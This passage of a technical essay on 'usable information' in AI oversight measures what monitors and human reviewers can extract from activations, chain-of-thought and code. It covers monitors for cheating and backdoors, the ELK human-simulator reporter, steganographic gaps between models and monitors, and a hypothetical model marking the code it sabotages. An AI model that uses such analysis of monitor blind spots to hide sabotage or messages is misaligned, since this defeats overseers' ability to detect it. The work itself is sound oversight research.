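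Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to two language models of the time, ELMo and RoBERTa. They tested five properties of English text: coarse and fine parts of speech, the grammatical relation between words, named entities, and whether a sentence expresses positive or negative sentiment. The predictive family consisted of linear functions whose outputs are converted into probabilities. The baseline was the model's input layer, which represents each word without context. One probe received the input layer and a row of zeros, and the other received the input layer and a deeper layer. For ELMo, which has two deeper layers, they obtained these results in bits:

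| Property | Layer 1 minus baseline | Layer 2 minus baseline | Layer 1 given baseline | Layer 2 given baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Fine part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

By subtraction, layer 2 has 0.04 bits less information about coarse parts of speech than layer 1. Given the input layer, the difference is 0.02 bits, so about half of the apparent loss concerned things the word alone already reveals. In RoBERTa, which has twelve layers after the input layer, part-of-speech information seemed to decay in the later layers. When Hewitt and colleagues conditioned on the input layer, they found that the information a reader could not get from the word alone persisted much deeper into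 the network. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the pattern.

The sentiment row also shows that these figures are estimates. If they were exact, conditioning could never give a lower figure than subtraction, because a probe that sees both inputs can always ignore the baseline. But for layer 1, conditioning gave 0.17 bits and subtraction gave 0.18, so training or sampling must have introduced a small error.

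Anwar and colleagues use the conditional form to compare two monitors that both know the prompt. One also reads the chain of thought and the other also reads the output. Let D be the usable information that the chain of thought adds to the prompt, minus the usable information that the output adds. Each actual monitor may have a higher loss than the best predictor in its family, and δ_cot and δ_out are these shortfalls. They prove that the chain-of-thought monitor has a lower expected log loss by at least γ if

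D ≥ δ_cot + δ_out + γ

The proof gives the exact advantage, D − δ_cot + δ_out, so the condition is stricter than it needs to be. A poor output monitor makes it easier for the chain-of-thought monitor to outperform it.

For an unlimited observer, D could never be positive, because Anwar and colleagues assume that the property depends only on the prompt and the output. An observer who can fully analyse the output has nothing to gain from the reasoning. A limited monitor, however, might well miss a few lines of cheating in a long program but understand a sentence in which the model plans to cheat. The reasoning is then the more accessible source, even though it would never rank higher by Shannon's measure.

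### The hidden diamond

In the diamond example from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a model predicts that the camera will show the diamond in place because a thief will tamper with the camera. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a second output that uses the model's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train the reporter on simple cases, where people can be confident of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones.

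This training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator converts the model's representation of the world into human terms. If the model represents what is at each point in space, the translator locates the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault or in a robber's pack. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the predicted footage and the planned actions, and reports that belief. If people make no mistakes in the simple cases, the two reporters give the same answers there and have the same training loss.

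Let the target be whether the diamond is still in the vault. Suppose that in the simple cases the diamond is gone half the time and any theft is plain to see. The footage then carries 1 bit of usable information about the target for a human overseer, and so do the answers of either reporter. In the hard cases, the diamond is also gone half the time, but the camera always shows it on its pedestal and the overseer cannot follow the planned actions. The footage then carries 0 bits, and so do the human simulator's answers, which are always "yes". If the model's beliefs are correct, the direct translator's answers still carry 1 bit.

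The training cases are so unhelpful because both reporters add 0 bits there, conditional on the footage. The direct translator adds its 1 bit only in the hard cases, where people cannot supply reliable labels.

How much usable information the activations carry depends on V. Christiano and colleagues argue that a model which predicts the picture because of the tampering must represent the tampering somewhere. The activations carry 1 bit of usable information if V includes the translation of that representation into human terms, and 0 bits if V includes only what a person can do with the raw numbers. Enlarging V would therefore make information about the diamond usable from the same activations, but no choice of V could provide information about a coin that nobody can see.

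### Christiano's two mechanisms

Conditional usable information expresses Christiano's first mechanism, direct checking, with B as the information the overseer already has. Checking a claim is often easier than finding the answer, and the definition allows for that if the source includes the claim and the target is whether the claim is correct. An overseer who cannot factorise 8,051 can still confirm that it equals 83 times 97.

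However, Christiano's set of accessible facts is closed, so an overseer can build one check on another indefinitely. Degrees of accessibility do not chain this way. Suppose the overseer starts from a known fact and infers ten more yes-or-no facts, each from the one before, with an independent 10% chance of error at each step. Each fact carries 0.53 bits about the next, but the starting fact carries less than 0.01 bits about the tenth, which the overseer gets right only 55% of the time. Chaining can also fail without any errors. If each of two steps takes 40 minutes and the overseer has an hour, V contains each step but not the two together.

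The definition does not cover the second mechanism, transfer, in which a model trained to report some facts also reports others. Transfer depends on what training produces, while I_V(X → Y) describes a source that already exists, so an overseer cannot use it to predict transfer before training. After training, the overseer can treat the new model's answers as a new source and measure their usable information on any questions with known answers.

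Friedl and colleagues show why this is a serious omission. They consider an agent trained to judge whether code is correct, using labels from an engineer who labels every training example correctly. The agent might learn to predict whether code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. Both fit the training labels perfectly, but they give different answers on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

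They prove a general version for agents that perform as well as possible under every change of conditions. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn the pattern of those mistakes, every such agent simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favour one such agent over another may still produce a simulator. The theorem does not rule out methods that do favour honest agents, for instance by using more than the agents' behaviour.

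### The last mile

Christiano's "last mile" fits the definition better. It is the processing t that turns raw activations X, for which I_V(X → Y) is small, into a description t(X), for which I_V(t(X) → Y) is large. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers a simple version, in which a linear function translates the model's concepts into the human's. Giving the human that function amounts to adding one simple processing step.

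Hewitt gives an example with three boxes that each take in a logic puzzle. The puzzle asks whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true, and nobody knows a fast method that always works. The first box prints such an assignment whenever there is one. The second prints the same assignment but replaces true and false with two nonsense words, and a coin toss when the box was built determined which word means true. The third prints a unique serial number for each puzzle.

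Suppose an overseer has the puzzle and enough time to check a few assignments, but not enough to search for a solution. The first box's output settles whether a solution exists. The overseer can also find out from the second box's output by trying both readings of the nonsense words and checking each against the formula. The serial number adds nothing. Mutual information cannot distinguish the three boxes, since the puzzle already determines the answer.

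Hewitt concludes that a system knows exactly what it makes easier to predict. He considers the objection that a network would then come to know more whenever researchers invented a better way to extract information from it. He replies that one could accept that what a network knows depends on who is trying to extract it. Alternatively, he says, the better method was always possible, so any successful extraction only sets a lower limit on what the network knows.

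The first reply is the natural one for accessible information. When an overseer gets a better extraction method, V grows and the overseer can extract more facts, although the model has not changed. The second reply suits the question of what the model knows. It is a reason not to infer that a model lacks some knowledge just because one overseer found no usable information about it.

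## Choosing a predictive family that matches the overseer

To calculate usable information, an overseer has to choose a predictive family V. At least four choices are plausible: linear classifiers applied to a model's activations, all fine-tuned versions of a language model of some fixed size, a single monitor with a fixed prompt, and a person with a time limit and tools. Each matches some real overseers but gives badly wrong figures for others.

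### Linear classifiers on activations

Suppose a model has 4,096 activations at some layer. A linear classifier for a yes-or-no fact multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability, as logistic regression does. The family contains one classifier for every choice of the 4,096 weights and the constant. Hewitt and colleagues used a family of this kind to study ELMo and RoBERTa.

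The classifier that best fits the training data is easy to find because the average log loss is a convex function of the weights. It has no local minimum above the lowest one, so adjusting the weights step by step leads towards the best fit. Sampling error remains, and Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee about it for linear predictors of a numerical target whose forecasts are bell curves with a variance of one.

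If the source, the target and the weights all have length at most 1, usable information cannot exceed 0.5 nats. With 10,000 examples, the theorem guarantees an estimate within 0.35 nats of the true value with 95% probability. A million examples reduce the margin to 0.035 nats. These are worst-case bounds, so actual errors may be much smaller.

Optional ignorance holds for a classifier with a constant term but fails without one. Suppose that one program in 100 has a backdoor, and that the activations are unrelated to backdoors but one of them always equals 1. With no input, a classifier without a constant can only forecast a 50% chance of a backdoor, for a loss of 1 bit. With the activations, it can use the one that always equals 1 to forecast 1% every time, which reduces the average loss to 0.08 bits. The activations would appear to carry 0.92 bits about backdoors, although the classifier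 has only learned that backdoors are rare.

The family of linear functions of the activations suits an automated monitor that a developer has trained on labelled activations. It overstates what a person can learn by looking at the raw numbers, and what an outside auditor can learn without access to the activations. Linear functions can also reveal more than the model's answers do. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* cites evidence that a linear function of the activations can sometimes distinguish true statements from false ones even when the model outputs the false ones. The family understates what a team can learn if it can train more complicated decoders, which could read a fact that the network encodes as the exclusive-or of two features.

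### Fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a particular task. Here V contains every predictor that a language model of a given design can become if training can change all its parameters. The source can be any text the model can read, such as an answer, a chain of thought or a program. Optional ignorance holds as long as no parameters are frozen.

Nobody can search such a family exhaustively, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* acknowledges that training a large language model is not guaranteed to reach the best predictor. The result also depends on the starting weights. An untrained network of the same design belongs to the same family, but fine-tuning it on a few thousand examples would normally give a much worse predictor than fine-tuning a pretrained one. So in practice, the figure describes what a developer can get from a particular pretrained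 model with a particular set of examples.

Ethayarajh and colleagues set out the standard way to estimate usable information for such a family:

1. Split examples with known labels into a training set and a held-out set, both drawn from the same distribution.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model to predict each training label from its input.
3. Fine-tune another copy on the same labels, but replace every input with an empty string. This copy can only learn how common each label is.
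4. For each held-out example, record the log loss of both copies on the correct label.
5. Average each copy's losses and subtract the average with the input from the average without it.

Each copy may fall short of the best predictor in the family. If the loss is 0.2 bits higher than the best achievable for the copy that sees the input, and 0.01 bits higher for the copy that doesn't, the estimate is 0.19 bits too low, ignoring sampling error. The estimate will usually be too low, because the copy that doesn't see the input only has to learn how common each label is, which is easy.

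Such a shortfall can come from having too few examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues checked for this on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Fine-tuning BERT on 80% of the training data gave the same average estimate as using all of it.

Overfitting can also lower the estimate of usable information. In one experiment, four small language models were fine-tuned on SNLI for ten passes through the data. By the tenth pass, the estimates were at their lowest for every model, although accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak. The models had become less certain of the right labels on held-out examples but still usually favoured them. An overseer who wants the best estimate therefore has to stop training before the model overfits.

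### Pointwise usable information

The same two copies also give a score for each example. Let g′ be the copy fine-tuned with inputs and g the copy fine-tuned with empty strings. The pointwise usable information of an input x with correct label y is

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

The estimate of usable information is the average number of bits by which seeing the input reduces the loss on each example in the held-out set.

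With three equally common labels, g gives each about 33%. If g′ gives the correct label 90%, the score is 1.43 bits. If it gives the correct label 25%, the score is −0.42 bits, because the input has made the forecast worse. Negative scores do not violate optional ignorance, which concerns the average over all examples. A score can be negative even when the prediction is correct. If one label makes up 80% of the data and g′ gives it 60% on an example where it is correct, the score is also −0.42 bits.

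Ethayarajh and colleagues published these scores in 2022 to find out why some datasets are harder than others. They used SNLI, the more varied MultiNLI, and CoLA, in which the label says whether a sentence is grammatical. BERT could use the most information from SNLI, less from MultiNLI, which has the same task, and the least from CoLA. Examples that BERT predicted correctly scored higher on average than those it got wrong, by 3.03 bits on SNLI, 2.87 on MultiNLI and 2.45 on CoLA. In all three datasets, predictions tended to be wrong when the score was below about 0.5 bits. With three equally common labels, a score of 0.5 bits means that BERT gave the correct label a probability of 47%.

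Some of the lowest-scoring examples were mislabeled. One SNLI pair is labeled "entailment" even though its first sentence describes a woman laughing and its second describes her as not laughing. The pair's score was −7.9 bits, so the fine-tuned model must have given that label a probability of about 0.1%.

To find out what BERT was using, the researchers fine-tuned further copies on altered inputs. In SNLI, the first sentence is the premise and the second the hypothesis. The table shows the average score for each correct label, in bits, rounded to two decimal places:

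| What BERT saw | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| Both, with the words in random order | 1.13 | 0.98 | 1.22 |
| The hypothesis without the premise | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| The premise without the hypothesis | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Words that appear in both sentences | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

When BERT had to judge whether a hypothesis followed from another sentence, word order hardly mattered, and the hypothesis alone provided about half of the information, even though the right answer depends on both sentences. The people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues in them. In a dataset of offensive posts, the full text carried 0.724 bits about the label, and a list of 50 potentially offensive words carried 0.490 bits. BERT could have got almost none of those 0.490 bits from whether the post was positive or negative in tone.

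An overseer faces a similar problem. A high usable information figure for the question "Does this reasoning describe cheating?" may mean that predictors in the family can follow the reasoning, or only that the cheating and honest examples differ in length or vocabulary.

*Data Checklist* turns this kind of investigation into ten tests, each of which compares an amount of usable information with a small tolerance (0.01 bits in the paper). One test checks whether a feature, such as length, carries any information about the label by itself. Another checks whether the full text adds any information beyond the feature.

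They applied the tests to datasets of human preferences, which developers use to train chat models. One dataset consists of pairs of Reddit comments, each labeled with the comment that got more upvotes. T5-base, a small language model, could use 0.117 bits of information about the label from the two comments, and 0.066 bits from the difference in their lengths alone. When the model already had the length difference, the text added 0.069 bits.

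The last two figures add up to 0.135 bits, which is more than the text alone provided. The length difference can be computed from the text, so it adds no Shannon information. If the gap isn't an estimation error, T5 could not fully compute the length difference from the text, and stating it made that information usable.

The researchers also used pointwise scores to remove training examples. From 43,000 pairs of replies labelled for harmlessness, they dropped those with negative scores and trained a larger model, Mistral-7B, on the remaining 35,000. The model gave the preferred reply the higher probability in 64.6% of test pairs, compared with 60.4% without removal and 60.7% after random removal. On a second dataset, removing almost half of the pairs barely changed this percentage and slightly lowered another measure. Scores from one family can thus be useful for a more capable model, at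 least for ranking examples.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* applies the procedure to product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to select or pass on each listing, then measured how much usable information the listing's text carried about that decision. They could not fine-tune GPT-5-mini, so they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to predict its decisions. Listings created before ChatGPT's release carried 0.645 bits, and later listings carried 0.788 bits. The maximum was 1 bit because the researchers had balanced the data so that the two decisions were equally common.

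Having GPT-5-mini reword the older listings raised the figure by only 0.018 bits, and regulated drug descriptions showed no detectable increase over the same period. The data are observational, so they do not establish that ChatGPT's release caused the change. The Etsy listings also showed an increase when measured with two other open models, but its size varied from 0.096 bits with Qwen3-8B to 0.166 with Gemma-3-12B. Substituting one family for another can therefore give the right direction for a change but a very inaccurate size.

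A family of fine-tuned models matches an overseer well if the overseer is itself a model fine-tuned on similar examples. The family overstates what can be learned by an overseer who has not seen those examples. Suppose a model adds the word "lantern" to a comment in every program it sabotages. Fine-tuning on labelled programs would soon reveal this, but a reviewer without the labels would have no reason to look for the word. The family understates what an overseer can learn if the overseer can do more than read the text. For example, a reviewer who runs a program may see at once that it crashes.

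### A single prompted monitor

A developer may instead give a capable model a fixed prompt, such as a request for the probability that a piece of reasoning describes cheating, and use its answers without further training. If the model's parameters and the method of reading off the probability are also fixed, V contains a single predictor. This removes the need to search V for the best predictor, but V then fails optional ignorance unless the monitor gives the same forecast for every input.

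Suppose that 10% of programs cheat. After reading the reasoning behind a program, the monitor gives cheating a probability of 70% if the program cheats and 30% if it does not. This separates the two groups perfectly, so raising an alarm above 50% would be right every time. But the monitor's loss is 0.515 bits on every program. If it gives 10% for an empty input, its average loss without the reasoning is only 0.469 bits, so the measured information is −0.046 bits.

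The figure also depends on how the monitor responds to an empty input. If it gives 50%, the loss without the reasoning is 1 bit and the measured information becomes 0.485 bits, even though there were only 0.469 bits of uncertainty to remove.

One obvious repair is to add only what optional ignorance requires, which is a constant forecast for every probability the monitor can give. The other is to let the overseer rescale the monitor's output, for example by applying logistic regression to it. The resulting family includes every constant forecast, and it also lets the overseer turn 70% into almost 100% and 30% into almost 0%.

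| Family | Loss without the reasoning | Loss with the reasoning | Measured information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor that gives 10% for an empty input | 0.469 | 0.515 | −0.046 |
| Monitor that gives 50% for an empty input | 1.000 | 0.515 | 0.485 |
| First monitor plus constant forecasts | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |
| First monitor plus rescaling | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 |

Adding constant forecasts prevents negative values, but the result is zero for a monitor that never confuses the two groups. Rescaling gives a more sensible answer if the overseer has enough labelled cases to learn the correction. A third option is to hold the model fixed and let V contain every prompt up to some length. One such prompt tells the model to ignore the text and answer 10%, so optional ignorance holds to the extent that the model follows such instructions.

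A predictive family that contains only the monitor, unmodified, fits an automated system that acts directly on the monitor's probabilities. It understates what a developer could learn by correcting those probabilities or writing a better prompt. It can also overstate what a reviewer learns if they see only whether the monitor raised an alarm, since an alarm at 51% would look the same as one at 99%.

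### A person with a time limit and tools

The overseer that matters most in Christiano's examples is a person. A reviewer might have 30 minutes, a search engine and a computer for running code, and have to state the probability that a program contains a backdoor. V would then contain every way this reviewer could get from the program to a probability, whether by reading it line by line, running tests, looking up an unfamiliar function or combining these.

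No algorithm can search a human reviewer's predictive family for its best member. An employer can offer instructions, practice and rewards for accuracy, but the result shows what the reviewer did under those conditions, not the best they could have done. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* draws the same distinction in defining human-usable information by what people in the aggregate could do rather than what a typical person would do.

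That paper also states, without argument, that human learners satisfy optional ignorance. This seems right for a reviewer who can decide not to open a file. It is less clear for someone who has already read a persuasive but misleading explanation and must forecast as if they had not. If their forecasts get worse and they cannot undo the effect, measured information could be negative for people too. Treating optional ignorance as true by definition would hide this failure.

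People also rarely give calibrated probabilities, meaning probabilities that match how often they are right. Suppose half of all programs have a backdoor, and an expert judges 95% of them correctly. If the expert always claims to be 95% sure, the average loss is 0.29 bits and the measured information is 0.71 bits. If the expert makes the same judgements but claims 99.9% certainty, the loss rises to 0.50 bits and the measured information falls to 0.50 bits. If the expert claimed complete certainty, a single mistake would make the loss infinite.

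The overseer's employer could correct the expert's figures using past results, but the family then describes the expert and the correction together. (Another option is to replace log loss with accuracy, as utility-based usable information allows.)

A survey in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* shows how hard it can be to get usable probabilities from people. Each participant read 20 Etsy listings and said how they would respond to each, such as by buying or skipping the product. They then used sliders to give the probability that a hypothetical guesser, who had the listing and some anonymised facts about them, would predict their choice, and the probability that the guesser would not. These should add up to 100%. The researchers excluded 155 of the 680 people who finished the survey because their two probabilities added up to more than 110% on over a fifth of the listings.

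Among the rest, the average loss was 0.891 bits for listings from before ChatGPT's release and 0.906 bits for later ones. The researchers could not realistically ask participants to forecast choices without a listing, so they assumed the average loss without one had stayed the same. On that assumption, human-usable information fell by 0.015 bits, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.044 to a rise of 0.014.

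The absolute amount is less certain. Participants responded favourably to about 36% of the listings, and forecasting from that rate alone would have a loss of 0.94 bits, leaving only about 0.05 bits for the listings to provide.

The survey measured how predictable people's own choices were rather than how well they could judge a fact. To adapt it for oversight, researchers would ask reviewers for the probability that a program contains a backdoor and score their answers against whether it does. They would also need a baseline equivalent to the copy trained on empty strings. Reviewers can't forget a program they have seen, so other people would have to forecast without seeing the programs, perhaps after learning how common backdoors are.

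Even then, the figure would describe people at one moment. Suppose a reviewer answers a balanced yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time in the first hour of a shift and 70% of the time in the last. With calibrated probabilities, the same kind of program carries 0.53 bits of usable information for the reviewer in the first hour and 0.12 bits in the last. Training raises the figure, and reviewers who receive the correct answers during a test may learn from them, which would change V while the researchers are measuring it.

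*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, a theoretical paper from 2025, models human evaluators more formally. It starts from an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle the hand appeared to have grasped it. A trainer who knew what these people believed could credit the reward to grasping the ball instead of hovering in front of it.

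The model describes an evaluator by a set of features, such as "the hand grasps the ball". Each feature ω has a value R(ω), which is how much the person likes it. After an observation o, the person believes that the feature is present to some degree, ε(o)(ω), and their feedback is

G(o) = Σ ε(o)(ω) × R(ω)

where the sum runs over all features. A trainer who knows the beliefs and the feedback for enough varied observations can solve for the values, at least as far as needed to score what the robot really did.

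The function ε is not yet a predictive family. It describes what a person actually believes after an observation, so it is a single rule, like the prompted monitor. Its values are also degrees to which a feature is present, not probabilities. Using ε to define V would require converting those values into forecasts and adding predictors that ignore the observation.

The paper also concedes that nobody can specify a real person's beliefs exactly, or even list all the features the person uses. It suggests approximating them with a large AI model that imitates the evaluator. A developer could prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tune it to do so, or use a version from an earlier stage of training, which might have similar blind spots. The paper tests none of these ideas. It also warns that a model may imitate what a person would say even if its internal representations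 don't match what the person believes.

### Is the definition circular?

These difficulties suggest a basic objection. The definition is meant to determine what an overseer can learn from a source, but applying it requires first specifying the set of predictors the overseer can use. Anyone who could specify that set correctly would apparently already know what the overseer can learn.

The objection is weak when resources define the family. "Every version of this 8-billion-parameter model" is a complete description, even if nobody yet knows how well those versions can detect cheating. Estimation provides new information, much as a programmer learns what a program outputs by running it. But nobody has an equivalent description for a person, since "whatever this reviewer can do in 30 minutes" doesn't specify what the set contains.

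A developer could avoid this circularity by calibrating V on questions with known answers. For example, the developer could plant backdoors in some programs, ask reviewers to find them, and measure how much information the reviewers use. The developer would then look for a family of models that gets about the same amount of information from the same programs, and use it in place of the reviewers on new questions. This approach relies on three assumptions.

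One assumption is that people and the chosen models find the same things difficult. Some evidence from simple language tasks supports this. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that SNLI examples on which more human annotators agreed with the recorded label had higher pointwise scores for BERT. Scores from different models correlated above 0.8 on SNLI, but only between 0.4 and 0.65 on CoLA, where there was less usable information.

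The Etsy results are less encouraging. The later listings made GPT-5-mini's decisions more predictable for machines, but the survey found no clear change for people. This comparison is rough because the two results come from different decisions and methods, but it suggests that a predictive family fitted to people on the older listings could have failed to match them on the newer ones.

The reply also depends on the questions with known answers resembling the ones that matter. In the diamond example, a family limited to the picture and one that can also translate the model's internal representation would both match people perfectly on simple thefts, so calibration on those cases cannot show which family matches the human overseer when a thief tampers with the camera.

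Choosing between such families requires some calibration questions that the overseer gets wrong but someone else can answer. Questions about planted backdoors qualify because the developer knows where the backdoors are, although a backdoor that a model develops on its own might look different.

Finally, the reply works only if someone can estimate usable information on the new questions once V is chosen. That estimate requires correct labels, which calibrating V does not supply. For a target that nobody can check, the developer has to assume that the amount measured on similar targets also applies.

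A developer may be able to bound what an overseer can learn without finding a family that matches the overseer exactly. The developer could measure usable information for a narrow family that the overseer can certainly imitate, such as a checklist of ten warning signs, and for a wide one that plausibly includes everything the overseer can do. A larger family never has less usable information than a smaller one inside it, as long as both can assign each answer a probability equal to its overall frequency. The overseer can therefore get at least 0.5 bits if the checklist provides that much, and no more than 0.01 bits if that is all the wide family provides.

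The upper limit is harder to defend because people can sometimes do things that a family of language models cannot, and because imperfect training makes estimates too low. When the two limits are far apart, the developer still does not know whether the fact is accessible.

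## Comparing what the model and the overseer can use

An overseer may be unable to use a source because the source contains nothing about the target, as with the hidden coin, or because the overseer cannot extract what it contains, as with the diamond. Comparing the overseer with the model can help separate these cases. If the model can predict a fact from a source and the overseer cannot, the source contains information that the overseer cannot extract.

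### The usable-information gap

Let M be the model's predictive family and O the overseer's. The usable-information gap is what the model can use from a source minus what the overseer can use from the same source:

Δ = I_M(X → Y) − I_O(X → Y)

Dividing by the model's amount gives the normalised gap:

Δ / I_M(X → Y) = 1 − I_O(X → Y) / I_M(X → Y)

If the model can use 0.8 bits and the overseer 0.2, the gap is 0.6 bits, and dividing it by the model's 0.8 bits gives a normalised gap of 0.75. The normalised gap reaches its maximum of 1 when the overseer can use nothing, and it is undefined when the model can use nothing. Normalising also stops rare facts, such as a backdoor in one program out of 100, from looking unimportant, as dividing by the V-entropy of the target does.

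Both formulas come from *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, by Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues. The paper compares a model that may be able to read a hidden message with a trusted observer that cannot, and calls the difference the steganographic gap. The same subtraction works for a model and its overseer.

A positive normalised gap has been interpreted as the fraction of the first observer's usable information that the second cannot access. This interpretation is reliable only if the first observer can do everything the second can. Suppose half of a set of programs are in a language only the model can read, the rest are in a language only the overseer can read, and half of the programs in each language have a backdoor. If the model and the overseer each find every backdoor in the programs they can read, each gets 0.5 bits and the gap is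 zero, even though the model can find many backdoors that the overseer cannot.

The gap also depends on which source the two observers share. In the hard cases of the diamond example, the predicted picture is useless to both observers, so the gap is zero. If they share the activations instead, the gap is 1 bit, provided that M includes the translation into human terms.

A model may represent the theft to predict the picture but still lack that translation, which is Christiano's last mile. If M contains only the answers the model can already give, both observers get 0 bits, so the gap is 0 even though the model represents the theft. M should therefore include decoders that a developer could train on the activations.

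### Replacing log loss with other measures of success

Log loss requires every observer to state probabilities, which people often do badly. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues add that comparing probabilities between language models is brittle and sensitive to differences in style, and that overseers often care more about measures such as accuracy. They therefore replace log loss with a utility function, u(y, c), which gives the value of response c when the target is y. The response can be a probability distribution, a single answer or a decision.

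A decoder, d, is a rule that turns an input into a response, and V is now a family of decoders. The highest expected utility without the source and with it are

U_V(Y) = sup over d in V of E[u(Y, d[∅])]

U_V(Y | X) = sup over d in V of E[u(Y, d[X])]

where "sup" stands for supremum, the counterpart of the infimum for a maximum. Utility-based usable information is the difference:

I^u_V(X → Y) = U_V(Y | X) − U_V(Y)

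The family must still satisfy optional ignorance, but for responses instead of forecasts. As before, this ensures that the measure is never negative and is zero when the source and target are independent.

Log loss is a special case. Let each response be a probability distribution and let u(y, c) = log₂ c(y), the logarithm of the probability given to the true value. This utility is minus the log loss, so the highest expected utility is minus the lowest expected loss:

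U_V(Y | X) = −H_V(Y | X) and U_V(Y) = −H_V(Y)

Subtracting gives H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X), which is the original definition of usable information.

For accuracy, the response is a single answer, and the utility is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. In the earlier exclusive-or example, the two coin tosses carry 0 bits for logistic regression but raise its accuracy by 25 percentage points.

The idea of valuing information by the decisions it improves is much older than usable information. *A Mathematical Theory of Pragmatic Information* (2026) attributes it to Stratonovich, who worked on statistical decision theory. In the classical version, an observation's value is the expected utility of the best decision with it minus that of the best decision without it. Usable information also restricts the decoders to those a particular observer can use.

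Suppose a reviewer must approve or reject programs, one in 100 of which has a backdoor. Approving a sound program scores 1 point, approving one with a backdoor loses 500, and rejecting any program scores 0. Without further information, approving everything would lose about 4 points per program on average, so the reviewer rejects everything and scores 0. A source that exposes every backdoor lets the reviewer approve all the sound programs, for an average of 0.99 points. If approving a backdoor lost 50 points instead, approving everything would average 0.49 points without the source, and the source would add 0.5. The source carries 0.08 bits of information per program in both cases.

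Measuring utility can also miss usable information. Suppose 10% of programs cheat on a test, and 20% of all programs contain a warning sign. Of the programs with the sign, 40% cheat, compared with 2.5% of the rest. An observer who can recognise the sign gets 0.14 bits from it. But the best guess is "not cheating" whether or not the sign is present, so recognising it doesn't improve accuracy. If the model recognises the sign and the overseer does not, the gap between them is 0.14 bits under log loss and zero under accuracy.

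### How the weaker observer can appear to learn more

The gap can be negative even when the model can do everything the overseer can. For example, let Y be 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, and let the source be an exact copy, X = Y. For the family of all predictors, the uncertainty about Y is 0.469 bits without the source and 0 with it, so the usable information is 0.469 bits.

A much smaller family has four predictors. The first gives 100% probability to Y = X when it is given the source X, and 50% to Y = 1 when it is given nothing. The other three ignore the source and always give Y = 1 a probability of 50%, 0% and 100% respectively. This family satisfies optional ignorance, because it has a constant predictor for every forecast the first predictor can make.

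Without the source, a forecast of 0% or 100% would sometimes give the true value zero probability, making the loss infinite. The best remaining forecast is 50%, with a loss of 1 bit. Copying the source reduces the loss to 0. The small family can therefore use 1 bit of information from the source, more than twice as much as the family of all predictors can.

| Family | Loss without X | Loss with X | Usable information |
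|---|---|---|---|
| All predictors | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Copy X, or always forecast 50%, 0% or 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the model has the first family and the overseer has the second, the gap is −0.531 bits and the normalised gap is −1.13. Both observers end up certain of the answer. The overseer appears to have learned more only because it could not forecast 90% and so started with a worse forecast.

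*Mecha-nudges for Machines* suggests comparing model families by calculating their usable information for the same source and target. That comparison can go wrong in this way. Language models fine-tuned with Ethayarajh and colleagues' procedure should largely avoid the problem, though, because the copies trained without inputs all have about the same loss.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues measured negative gaps in practice. They used two open language models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (about 14 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (about 3 billion). The larger model wrote reasoning for three sets of questions: school mathematics problems (GSM8k), harder questions in mathematics, business, chemistry and physics (MMLU-Pro), and puzzles about the final state of a repeatedly flipped coin (CoinFlip). Each model then answered each question immediately, once from the question alone and once with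 the reasoning added.

The table gives accuracy in percent before and after adding the reasoning. The last two columns compare the models in percentage points, and a positive number means the larger model did better.

| Questions | Larger model | Smaller model | Difference in gains | Difference in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 32.3 → 91.2 | 14.8 → 92.7 | −19.1 | −1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.7 → 70.6 | 30.3 → 62.4 | −5.3 | +8.2 |
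| CoinFlip | 51.4 → 100 | 51.1 → 97.5 | +2.2 | +2.5 |

On GSM8k and MMLU-Pro, the smaller model gained more because it could answer far fewer questions unaided. On CoinFlip, both models started at about chance, and the gap was slightly positive.

The two models read slightly different text, because the smaller one's had the numbers spelled out in words. This explains little of the negative gaps. When the larger model also read the spelled-out version, the difference in gains was only −1.0 points on GSM8k and +0.3 on MMLU-Pro. But the spelled-out numbers may explain most of the smaller model's final 1.5-point lead on GSM8k, since the larger model also scored 1.1 points higher with them.

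### Three repairs

The simplest repair is to compare what the two observers still do not know after seeing the source:

R = H_O(Y | X) − H_M(Y | X)

In the example with the copied source, both terms are zero, so R is zero. Xu and colleagues proved that V-entropy never rises when a family grows, so R cannot be negative if M includes every predictor in O. The equivalent of R for accuracy is the difference in final accuracy. By this measure, the larger model leads by 8.2 points on MMLU-Pro instead of trailing by 5.3.

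The two measures differ by exactly the difference in starting points:

R = Δ + H_O(Y) − H_M(Y)

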